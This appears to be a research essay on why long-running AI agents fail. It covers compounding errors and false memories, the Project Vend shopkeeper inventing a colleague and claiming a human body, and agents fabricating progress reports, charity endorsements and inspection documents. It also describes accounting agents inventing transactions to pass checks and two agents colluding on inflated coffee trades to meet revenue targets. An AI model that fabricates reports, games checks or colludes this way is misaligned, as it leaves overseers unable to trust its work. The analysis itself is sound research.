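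The two findings are compatible because the models saw different kinds of mistakes. Sinha and colleagues left only wrong totals in the record, while Cheng and colleagues showed whole solutions with their reasoning. In a number puzzle where Cheng's team could compare the structure of solutions, the models' new attempts resembled the faulty solution more closely than attempts made from scratch did. A vending agent's record gives the model much more to imitate than a wrong total does, because it is full of complete arguments that a supplier must be a thief.

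A model's own answers can have this effect too. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted a mistake into a conversation as the user's suggestion or as the model's earlier reply. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did up to 38% worse on spatial mathematics problems and up to 40% worse on coding. Among smaller models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once reduced performance by at least another 14%. In the vending runs, o3-mini got stuck repeating one message even though it was a reasoning model.

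Some kinds of training can reduce the effect. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers, and put artificial mistakes into the training conversations. The resulting models did 43–60% better after a bad start than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, instead trained models to imitate examples of someone correcting an artificial mistake, and found no significant improvement. Even when a model noticed its own error, it often repeated it. The artificial errors differed from the models' own, which helps to explain why practice on a model's own attempts works better.

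### When notes preserve a mistake

The usual remedy for forgetting is to let the agent keep notes outside its context window. *MarkovSim* (2026) points out that these notes help only if the agent retrieves the right one at the right time. The vending agents rarely read theirs. An agent that does read its notes can still be misled by a mistaken one, because it looks the same as a correct one.

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied agents that write an explanation of each failed attempt and read it before trying again. In 16 ALFWorld household tasks, the agents repeatedly misremembered what they were supposed to find. None of their 121 explanations named the right object, and the agents relied on these explanations more than on the correct task, which the simulation gave them again before every attempt.

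The researchers then replaced the agents' explanations with facts that a program extracted from the record of each attempt. The share of notes that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, but the agents solved only 3 of the 16 tasks. The false notes were therefore not the only obstacle, and perhaps not the main one in most of these tasks.

A false belief can also survive when an agent updates its notes. *KEEPER* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrite a summary of their history. A false claim in one version can pass into the next along with the correct facts. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) reviews related studies, including one in which agents followed their stored experiences so closely that errors in those experiences spread to later tasks.

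The vending agents could maintain a false belief without using notes. Haiku wrote to its supplier every day, so its context window always contained a recent statement that the goods had never arrived. The supplier's original confirmation, with its expected delivery date, would eventually have dropped out of the window. Forgetting and self-conditioning can work together when the software deletes the evidence and the agent keeps repeating its conclusion.

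### When the agent does not check again

An agent with a false belief, such as one about a missing delivery, can still recover by using its tools to check the business again. It does not need to remember the right answer if a tool can supply it, so a failure to check has little to do with memory.

An agent may not check the facts because what it already believes gives it no reason to. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that fails to reach an online service several times and saves the conclusion that the service doesn't work. It then avoids the service, so it never discovers that the fault was temporary. The paper calls this a self-reinforcing error and proposes that agents store several possible explanations with probabilities instead of a single conclusion.

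YC-Bench describes a failure that forgetting or missing notes cannot explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had recorded in its notes that the company held $152,000, and it left that figure unchanged while the real balance fell to −$3,000. The simulation reports the current balance at the start of every turn and always shows the model its notes, so both the true figure and the outdated one were in view. In the same run, Sonnet wrote itself a rule to take on one task at a time, then accepted four on the next turn without inspecting any of them.

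Models that inspected tasks more often tended to do better, but not consistently. Claude Opus 4.6, which earned the most in YC-Bench, inspected tasks 1.10 times for every task it accepted, and GPT-5.4, in third place, did so 1.43 times. Several unprofitable models almost never inspected anything. But GLM-5 came second with only 0.26 inspections per accepted task, and Grok 4.20 came last with 0.65. Grok correctly recorded in its notes that it had a month of money left and named a client to avoid. With six days of money left, it accepted work from another client for whom it had never completed a task successfully.

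### How a small daily risk adds up

An agent can also fail late in a run without any decline in its memory or judgement, simply because it has had more days on which to make a serious mistake. Suppose that it has a fixed chance each day of making an error from which it never recovers. Its chance of getting through a year is then

chance of a clean year = (1 − daily risk)^365

| Daily risk of an unrecovered error | Chance of a clean year | Days until the chance of having avoided one falls to half |
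|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 69% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 96% | 6,931 |

An agent with a 1% daily risk of failure would nearly always fail within a year, while one with a 0.1% risk would usually succeed. A one-day test would hardly distinguish them. Sinha and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that a small gain in accuracy at each step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. If the model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of a perfect record falls to half after about ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps.

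A constant daily risk of failure could explain much of the variation in the first vending runs. Sonnet's sales lasted 102 days on average over five runs, which corresponds to a risk of at most about 1% a day. At that risk, one run might fail in its third week and another last most of a year by chance alone. Five runs are too few to show whether the risk was constant, and self-conditioning would make it rise after the first mistake.

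The calculation also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If an agent makes a serious mistake on 1% of days but corrects nine out of ten of them, its daily risk of an unrecovered error is 0.1%, and its chance of getting through the year rises from 2.6% to 69%. If it corrects 99 out of 100, the chance is 96%. An agent that makes a serious mistake on 10% of days would still have a 69% chance if it corrected 99 out of 100.

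A slow recovery is also much better than none, since a business can make money without a perfect year. Suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of breaking down each day it is working properly, and a 10% chance of recovering each day after it breaks down. Over a long period, it will be working about 91% of the time. If its daily chance of recovering is only 1%, this falls to 50%.

Models can be fairly good at recovering from a mistake within a single problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step of its reasoning to make it wrong, and had the model continue from there. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake in about 45% of cases, corrected the mistake openly in 27%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%. These rates can't simply be applied to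 a vending business, because the model in the experiment still had the original question in its context, whereas an agent that is wrong about a delivery has to use a tool to find out what is in storage.

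## Why did an AI shopkeeper invent a colleague and claim to be human?

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Unlike the agents in the vending simulation, it had people to tell it when it was wrong, but on one occasion it answered their corrections with more false statements. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent described a conversation with an employee who did not exist, and by the next morning it was claiming to wear a blazer. Anthropic does not know what triggered this.

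### A real shop with simulated parts

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It also answered messages from customers, nearly all of whom worked at Anthropic. It could search the real web, change prices at the checkout and keep notes.

Claudius's instructions called it the owner of a vending machine. They gave it a name, an email address, a starting balance and the address of its "home office". They also told it that it was "a digital agent" and that people at Andon Labs would do physical work, such as restocking, for an hourly fee.

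Some of what Claudius believed about its surroundings was false:

- Its email tool could not send real email.
- The wholesaler it wrote to was Andon Labs, whose staff played the part without telling it.
- It talked to customers through Slack, a workplace messaging service, although its developers had told it that it was using email.

### From Sarah to the blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking plans with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius responded irritably and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". As the exchange continued overnight, it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

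The next morning, Claudius said it would deliver products to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team with a tool that could not send them.

At some point Claudius noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic security at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person, as an April Fool's joke. Nobody had held such a meeting or played such a joke. Claudius gave the April Fool's explanation to the puzzled employees, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

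Most of these inventions answered an objection to an earlier one. When the employee said that Sarah did not exist, Claudius could have searched its records for the conversation, but instead it claimed a history with Andon Labs that began with a contract signed in person. Only someone with a body could have done that. The offer to deliver goods in a blazer also implied a body, though Anthropic's account mentions no objection that prompted it. After employees pointed out that Claudius had no body, the imaginary meeting explained why it had claimed one and put the blame on somebody else.

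Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in the vending simulation by comparing the times of two real events, whereas Claudius recovered by accepting another false story, which included the true detail that it was not human. Anthropic says it isn't clear how Claudius recovered.

The episode is hard to classify as a mistake or a lie. Claudius's instructions said it was a digital agent, so its claim to be human would count as a lie under the rule Andon Labs applied to false prices. But an agent deliberately deceiving its customers would have had little reason to alert the security team.

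### Inventions, bad prices and discounts

Claudius also invented things on ordinary days. For a time, it told customers paying through Venmo, a payment app, to send money to an account that did not exist. Anthropic mentions no argument or confusion about identity in this case. Claudius needed a specific detail and produced a plausible one, and it may have invented Sarah the same way.

Other failures involved no invented facts. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the United States for $15 per six cans, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 beside a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and kept selling it after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a type of citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

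An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Other employees then wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost. It sold many of them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

Claudius was also too accommodating. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee asked whether it made sense to offer Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up "99%" of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

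Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant such requests. That fits the discounts, but eagerness to please doesn't explain why Claudius failed to order the Irn-Bru. The failures also need different fixes. Requiring Claudius to look up costs before quoting a price could have prevented the loss on the cubes, and including a fixed payment account in its instructions could have protected customers' money. Neither would have stopped it from giving discounts it had just decided to abolish. Andon Labs later gave the agent better tools for a second phase of the shop.

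### Was it playing the part of an owner?

Claudius's instructions gave it a name, an office and a business, as if it were a person, and such a role can change how a model describes itself. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) gave sixteen openly available models different roles and asked each of them four questions about their knowledge. One role was a small business owner who had built a successful restaurant from scratch. In that role, the models acknowledged being AI in 0.6% of their answers to the first question, which asked how they had acquired their expertise, and in an average of 34.3% across all four questions. With neutral instructions, the average was over 99%.

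However, those instructions described a human career, while Claudius's described a digital agent. Diep's questions also allowed the model to answer in character, since none asked directly whether it was an AI.

*RealityTest* (2026) measured how often models admit to being AI when asked directly, using questions that real people had written or spoken. It placed models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions about revealing their identity. The best performers admitted to being AI 75–91% of the time without a role and 52–78% of the time with one. Among the newer Claude models, Haiku 4.5 admitted it in 92% of its answers in a role, Opus 4.6 in 66% and Sonnet 4 in 52%. The test also counted evasive replies as failures, so the remaining answers were not all claims to be human.

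The model behind Claudius could keep up a human persona when told to, though Claudius had no such instruction. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, researchers instructed Claude 3.7 and two other models to maintain a human persona. They then tested each model with five questions or appeals, such as "Are you a bot?", repeating each one 20 times. None of the models ever admitted to being an AI.

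A role may therefore have made the claim to be human more likely, but it cannot explain the timing, because Anthropic describes one set of instructions for the whole experiment and the episode lasted less than two days. An instruction to answer honestly about being an AI might still have helped. In Diep's separate test with a neurosurgeon's role, adding the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the share of answers that acknowledged being AI from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%.

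### Did the set-up mislead it?

Anthropic concedes that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive and that Claudius discovered some of them, including that it was using Slack. This gave Claudius some reason to distrust what people told it. It had also been dealing with supposed wholesalers who were really Andon Labs staff, so its picture of who worked where was inaccurate. Both facts could have made it easier for Claudius to believe in a Sarah at Andon Labs and to dismiss the employee who denied that she existed.

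But nothing in the deception suggested that Claudius had a body. Anthropic does not say that Claudius discovered anything about the set-up just before it mentioned Sarah, and reports no attempt to rerun the episode without the deception. Researchers could test this explanation by restoring the agent's record from the afternoon of 31 March and continuing it many times, with and without the false information about email and wholesalers.

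### Human characters in the training text

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah trace the shopkeeper's claim about wearing a blazer to the text models learn to predict, which is mostly by and about people. They argue that a model first learns to imitate the many characters in this text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. Because many of those characters are human, the model sometimes portrays the assistant as a human being. They give a similar example from OpenAI's o3, which sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made a mistake while copying a number from the screen.

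An experiment on three other models supports part of this explanation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded internal activity while the models played 275 roles and while they answered as themselves. The researchers used the difference between the average activity in the two conditions to calculate a direction that shows how close a model is to its usual assistant character. They then pushed the models' activity away from that character.

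One of the models, Qwen 3 32B, was given the role of a debugger. When asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model, but after the push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. In the role of an economist, it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma 2 27B, by contrast, rarely took on a human identity and usually took on nonhuman ones.

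Lu and colleagues also measured how far the models moved from the assistant character in ordinary conversations of up to 15 turns. The models moved little when the subject was programming or writing, and much further when users discussed their emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in how far the next reply was from the assistant character, and the researchers concluded that this message mattered more than the model's previous position.

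This may help explain why the episode got worse and then ended abruptly. Employees were asking Claudius about its clothes and body, which made its own nature the subject of the conversation. Once they returned to snacks and orders, their messages would have made its usual character more likely again. But nobody made these measurements on Claudius, and they do not explain how the episode began, because Claudius invented Sarah while discussing restocking, the sort of practical task that kept the other models in character.

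### A long history, or one false claim after another?

Anthropic presents the episode as an example of how unpredictable models can be when they work with a long record. A month of shopkeeping gave Claudius far more material to confuse than a short conversation would. But the evidence that length alone makes a model lose track of being an AI is weak. *RealityTest* compared conversations with 0, 5, 10 and 20 turns before the identity question and found no general trend. After 20 turns, the same model might admit to being an AI more often in one situation and less often in another. Twenty turns is very short compared with a month, so much longer histories could still have an effect.

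The earlier claims in the record explain more. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that they often answered wrongly, and the models justified their wrong answers with further false claims. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%. Claudius may have been in a similar position. On any other day it could presumably have said that it had never been to a contract signing, but now it had an earlier claim to support.

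Both of those models are obsolete, but Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found the same tendency in newer ones. The study checked the claims in long factual answers from small Qwen3 models. A claim was more likely to be false after a false claim than after a true one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model compared and 1.71 in the largest. The largest model was more accurate overall, and 29% of its claims were false after a true claim, which works out to about 50% after a false one.

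A difficult topic could produce several errors in a row without one causing the next. To test whether one false claim contributes to another, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to guide the smaller one's choice of words only in the gap between the two claims. This prevented 21–60% of the second false claims, which is good evidence that the first contributes to the second. The effect occurred within single answers, whereas Claudius's story developed over many messages. Experiments by Sinha and colleagues, in which a record of earlier errors caused new ones, suggest that the effect can carry over from one message to the next.

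These explanations fit together fairly well. Training on human text gave the model human characters to draw on, its role as an owner made one of them suitable, and each false claim made another more likely. The explanations account for how the episode developed better than how it began. Claudius may have invented Sarah without any special trigger, since it had also invented a payment account, and models produce plausible names and details all the time. The episode was unusual in how far Claudius took the story after somebody challenged it.

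### Were other shops affected?

By August 2025, Andon Labs had placed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents running them had used six language models, served more than 500 people and made over $14,000 in sales. None had earned a meaningful profit, even though staff often stepped in to help. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) includes other agents that invented colleagues, tools and documents, but no others that claimed to have a human body.

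The closest parallel to Sarah came from an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Lukas Petersson asked it who on its team made sure that prices were fair. It described a pricing and finance team with four members, none of whom existed. When he asked for their names, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had none and should not make up real ones. It then chose four "generic" names, including Alex Martinez and Luis Gomez, and presented them as the staff. The model knowingly made up these names, but nobody has shown that Sarah was invented knowingly.

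An agent running on GPT-5 invented a tool, telling Axel Backlund that it used a script to fill an Amazon shopping cart and left a person to place the order. When he doubted that the script existed, the agent replied that the script ran on a separate server and so would not appear in the list of tools. Asked for details, it gave a name, five inputs and a sample command. When Backlund then threatened to replace it or shut it down, it offered to stop using the script but never admitted that the script did not exist. Like Claudius, the agent told a more detailed story when challenged, but it never claimed to be human.

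In the third case, gpt-oss-20b could not find a safety inspection report that Petersson had requested. It considered telling him so, but instead sent a summary of an imaginary inspection with a made-up link to the full document. It also claimed to have emailed him a copy, although it had just reasoned that it could not send email. Agents in other settings also report work that nobody has done.

Andon Labs says that practically all the deception it found was inventing something to please a customer, but it treats most of its agents' false statements as unintentional. An agent might have lost the correct information from its context window or failed to check with a tool, and it usually apologized when someone corrected it. In the pricing team and shopping cart cases, the first question also assumed that something existed. Petersson asked who was on the team, and Backlund asked how the agent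 was interacting with Amazon. A model that tends to go along with its customers could easily accept such an assumption.

The same readiness to please cost the shops money, at least on paper. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. During a "happy hour" it offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the happy-hour orders, which it estimated would cost $493,345 to fill and bring in $40. Another customer pretended to have a budget of $1 million for language-processing algorithms, and an agent tried to email the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a human reviewer stopped the email.

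Some agents also became more dramatic over time, especially when they wrote to each other. In one shop, a Claude Sonnet 4 agent acted as chief executive over two others. Customers were asking for refunds, and the Andon Labs staff who handled them by hand had not replied for about half an hour. The agent declared an "empire nuclear payment apocalypse" and filled its task list with useless entries in the same style. Its language resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's threats to its supplier, and both agents had mistaken a delay for a disaster.

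These examples do not show how often agents make things up, because Andon Labs selected them and customers tried to trick the agents several times a day. The company's automatic monitors had access to only short stretches of each record and often could not verify whether a statement was true, so they may have missed less obvious fabrications.

The agents also had trouble telling who other people were. Andon Labs' software showed the agents only the display names of Slack users, and some customers copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee. These customers persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody received one because a person had to approve every purchase.

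## Why do agents report work they have not done?

In June 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff started HurumoAI with two AI agents as co-founders and three as employees. He was the only human in the company. He built the agents on Lindy.AI, a commercial platform. They had memories and could use email, Slack, text messages and the phone, according to Newser's *Startup founder goes all in on AI workers, chaos ensues*. Their product was Sloth Surf, a web app that sends an agent to watch the videos a user was about to procrastinate with, then emails the user a summary.

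The agents soon began to describe progress that had not happened. They had plans for development, user testing and marketing, but Ratliff wrote in Wired that much of the activity "was all made up", according to Dataconomy's *A reporter let AI agents run a fake company and chaos followed* (2025). He told the agent acting as chief technology officer to report only what was real.

In a later interview, Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff said that agents still phoned him unprompted to describe a day's work they had never done. He estimated, without counting, that about 10% of what they told him was invented, and said he had got used to working out which parts. The company released its app, which attracted some users, but after almost a year the company had raised no money.

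These agents made things up during ordinary work, as did the shopkeeper agent that invented a colleague called Sarah. They would have faced no penalty for reporting that they had made no progress, since Ratliff had asked only for the truth.

### A rejection becomes an endorsement

The AI Village shows more clearly how one false report leads to others. The research group AI Digest runs this project, in which models from several companies pursue a shared goal, often for weeks. Each agent has its own computer and memory file, and the agents talk to each other in a group chat.

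Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes what agents in the Village did when their goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks whether people are eligible for benefits, and the four Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered. Two of its representatives wrote separately, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both turned the tool down.

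Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that the charity had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which counted as "social proof". The claim then grew from email to email:

- Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded. In fact another agent in the Village, OpenAI's o3, had done that.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and that the agents were bringing in one or two other charities as well.
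- Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes.
- Opus 4.1, which had understood its own rejection correctly, ended up telling people that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

Forgetting cannot explain the last of these, because Opus 4.1's memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim about social proof, and the software included that file in every prompt. Tekofsky calls this doublethink, because the model seemed to hold two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

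The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, counting a second campaign for a daily puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false statements. Most also went to addresses the agents had made up, so only a few dozen reached anyone. AI Digest later told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email.

A misleading note from another agent in the shared record can spread a falsehood, but agents also invent claims without one, as they did in the puzzle campaign. Most of them wrote accurately at first and began inventing things after five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 invented the claim that many teachers already used the game as a warm-up, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and user numbers.

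Other models sent too few emails for a fair comparison. GPT-5 sent seven and made up endorsements in some of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all of them truthful, but several of the Claude agents would have looked honest too if they had stopped after seven.

### How an invention becomes a record

These cases suggest a sequence of four steps:

1. Somebody asks for an update, or the agent's role seems to require one. The model has learned from a great many progress reports, so it continues with text that looks like a progress report, with finished tasks, figures and next steps.
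2. The agent writes this text without looking anything up. A report is an ordinary message, and the software delivers it whether or not the agent called a tool first.
3. The report goes into the agent's memory or a shared chat. The note preserves the claim but not its origin.
4. Later, the same agent or another one reads the note and cites it as a record of what happened, often adding details.

The best evidence for the first step is the reasoning Sonnet 3.7 wrote before it invented its user numbers, which was just the phrase "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". The model had identified a kind of sentence that promotional emails usually contain and then supplied one. The phrase mentions no source for the numbers and no intention to deceive. Among 16 models that each ran for dozens to hundreds of hours, Tekofsky found no case of an agent stating a plan to lie in its reasoning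 and then lying.

An incident with o3 shows the second step. It had been leading the other agents in organizing an event, and members of the public pushed for a vote on whether it should keep leading. When they asked for the result, o3 announced one in its own favour without checking, though a single lookup would have given it the correct answer. Sonnet 3.7 looked at the votes and found that 9 out of 13 were against o3.

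HurumoAI's agents often could not have checked so easily. Ratliff hired a human intern for them to supervise, but they had trouble remembering what they had asked her to do, so they could hardly verify that she had done it. An agent that is expected to account for the day but has no usable record of it can honestly say only that it doesn't know. Ratliff said his agents tended to make something up instead.

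The third and fourth steps made these inventions hard to remove. R&D World reports that when one of Ratliff's agents fabricated something, the fabrication stayed permanently in its memory, and the agent would later recall it as true. Kyle, the agent acting as chief executive, claimed to have a Stanford degree and said the company had raised a seven-figure investment.

An invention can also begin as an openly fictional placeholder. When o3 got stuck setting up a Twitter account, it proposed a made-up name and password to keep going. This is harmless as long as the note labels them as placeholders, but the Village's software compresses memories over time and may drop the label while keeping the name. Tekofsky's team found that o3 created such data, and later forgot it was fake, far more often than the other agents.

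Some reports in the Village described work that the agent had only imitated. Claude Opus 4 raced through a set of tasks by writing descriptions of documents instead of the documents, and reported success. Sonnet 3.7 announced that it had programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot. It also reported sending promotional emails for its online store and creating Instagram and Google pages for the store, but a fan wrote to tell it that none of this had happened.

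### A true record can lose to a false one

An agent that learns to distrust its records may reject true ones. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (Davis, 2025) describes a morning in the AI Village when this happened. Davis had commented on Claude Opus 4.5's blog, asking whether models trained to follow instructions were too gullible to work as agents. Opus replied, then mentioned the reply in the group chat.

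Sonnet 4.5 read the message and mistook the comment for one on its own blog. It searched its four posts, found nothing, and announced a "false completion", meaning a report of work that nobody had done. It had already announced three others that day. Opus checked its own blog, but clicking the comment icon opened an empty reply form, so it concluded that it had never replied and wrote a second reply.

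Opus then opened the full page and saw both replies. It still published an essay that called the first reply a hallucination but also said that the reply existed. About an hour after Sonnet's announcement, a reader's comment led Opus to tell the other agents that it had not hallucinated.

Sonnet's warning was sensible in general but wrong in this case. Sonnet had checked carefully but in the wrong place, and Opus gave its confident report more weight than a correct note in Opus's own memory. The error then went through the same steps as the charity's supposed endorsement and ended up in a published article.

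This kind of confusion was still occurring in August 2026. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, reports that Opus 4.5 read messages it had recently sent, did not remember sending them and wondered whether someone had hacked it. A language model's only record of its past actions is the text in its context, so failing to remember an action is very weak evidence that it did not happen, and the message history was a better source.

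### Entries that exist to pass a check

Agents can also create false records because they need them to pass a test. The clearest case comes from AccountingBench, which the company Penrose released in July 2025. Models kept the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, using a year of its financial data. At the end of each month, they had to "close the books" by recording every transaction in the right account and showing that the totals agreed with the bank's.

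After the first month, the best models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's. Later in the year, overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). The company did not use these books, so nobody lost money. Penrose ran each model three times and charted its most accurate run, so a typical run was probably worse.

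The models had passed Penrose's checks along the way. To see how, take an invented example in which a company's ledger shows $50,000 in cash and its bank statement shows $48,800. A $1,000 customer payment that is in the ledger but has not yet reached the bank explains most of the difference. The other $200 comes from a different customer payment that the agent recorded twice by mistake. An honest agent would find the duplicate and delete it. An agent trying only to pass the check could instead add a $200 expense that never occurred. That would lower the ledger balance to $49,800, leaving a difference of exactly the $1,000 in transit. The check would pass, even though the books would now contain both the duplicate payment and a false expense.

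Penrose found that models invented transactions or pulled in unrelated ones. One agent, struggling with a mismatch, wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". Members of the Penrose team said on Hacker News that the errors looked more like reward hacking, which means satisfying a measure without doing what it is supposed to measure, than pure hallucination. Running out of context does not fully explain the errors, since each month began with a fresh context window and the models could look up earlier decisions with a tool.

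The false entries made later months harder. A model might find at the start of a month that its balance differed from the bank's by over $100,000. It then tended to do nothing, or to make a quick first pass without cleaning up the data, which added more errors. Claude sometimes made this worse by giving up on its tools. After a program failed two or three times, Claude would usually stop using it for the rest of the session, even after fixing the fault.

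Participants in the discussion disagreed with Penrose's claim that a human accountant would never behave like this. They pointed out that human bookkeepers often add entries, called plug entries, to make accounts agree. The comparison supports the view that the check itself creates the temptation.

Almost any check would have helped prevent HurumoAI's invented progress, because Ratliff's agents faced none. The agent in AccountingBench, however, invented an entry to get past a check, and repeating that check more often would only have given it more reasons to invent. Preventing this behaviour requires a check that a false entry can't satisfy, such as confirming that each transaction has a matching document.

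An older example falls between the two. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulated a software company with 175 office tasks and colleagues whom agents could message. One agent could not find the person it was supposed to question on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to match. This made it look as if the agent had found the right person, but its messages would still go to the other user. Another agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, received a name, and treated the task as finished without contacting that person. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks.

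Current models can still exploit weak performance measures when they have a reason to. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates a coffee market and gives each of two roasting companies a revenue target of $20,000. When GPT-6 Astra ran both companies, each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each recorded $30,000 in revenue from swapping nearly identical goods. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the second company, GPT-6 Astra proposed the same trade on the first day, but Sonnet declined even though it had the same target.

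These records accurately described trades that took place in the simulation, but the prices were invented. Two GPT-6 Astra agents also traded this way when their target was net income and the accounting rules let them keep the purchased coffee on the books at $1,000 per kilogram, although its market price was about $17 per kilogram. A rule that revalued stock at the end of the period would have cancelled nearly all of the profit.

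Honest bookkeeping also remains difficult. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models 160 accounting tasks in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. No model passed more than 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, or more than 2.6% all eight times. These figures cover mistakes of every kind, not fabrication specifically. But Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a relevant failure in which a model may find a discrepancy early in its work, then leave it out of its final entry or contradict it. Better searching would not fix this, because the model had already found the information.

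### What reduces false reports?

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to make things up, but the results have been mixed. Ratliff asked his agents for real progress only, but they continued to invent some of it. Penrose explicitly told its models not to game its checks, which made the behaviour less common at first, but the models eventually ignored the instructions. If an agent has no record of what it did, telling it to be honest doesn't provide one, although it may make the agent more willing to admit that the record is missing.

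A stronger approach is for the software to build the report from the log it already keeps of every tool call and result. It can list the files changed, emails sent and tests run, and leave the model to explain them. In the household-task experiment by Dixit and colleagues, notes built this way were far more accurate than the agents' own, though the agents still failed most of the tasks.

A log helps an agent only if the agent can still read it later. InfoQ (2026) describes an experimental feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one context window to the next while its earlier windows remain searchable. An agent that doubts a note can therefore look for the original event, though it still has to do the checking itself. Under the older method, the software compressed the history into a summary, and an agent that relied on this alone could check one summary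 only against another.

Developers can also require evidence for each claim. *FinBalance* (2026) tests models on the accounts of imaginary businesses and makes them cite the supporting documents for every entry in the books. It then compares their answers with a correct ledger. Some of the documents supplied look plausible but are irrelevant to the accounts, so a model can't succeed by citing just any document it was given.

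The software has to inspect this evidence, because a model can invent a citation as easily as it can invent a result. The gpt-oss-20b agent that made up a safety inspection for Andon Labs included a link to the full report, and a program that tried to open the link would have found the problem. Such checks work well for claims about files, payments and messages. They are less useful for a claim that a charity found a tool "valuable", because somebody has to read the charity's email and judge what it meant.

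Limiting idle discussion may also help, though there is little evidence for this. Ratliff once joked to his agents about a company offsite. They exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, and used up $30 of credit before he shut them down. They did no work in that time, but the plans they discussed could have ended up in their memories as fact. In his interview on Clearer Thinking, Ratliff discusses why agents need events that start them working and conditions that make them stop. An agent that runs only when it has a task has fewer occasions to write a report when it has done no work. Nobody has measured how much this reduces fabrication.

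### When a report leaves out the obstacle

A report can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose someone asks an agent to check three bank accounts against the company's records, and the file for the third account is missing. The agent checks two and correctly reports that they match the records. A reader who isn't told about the missing file will probably assume that all three match.

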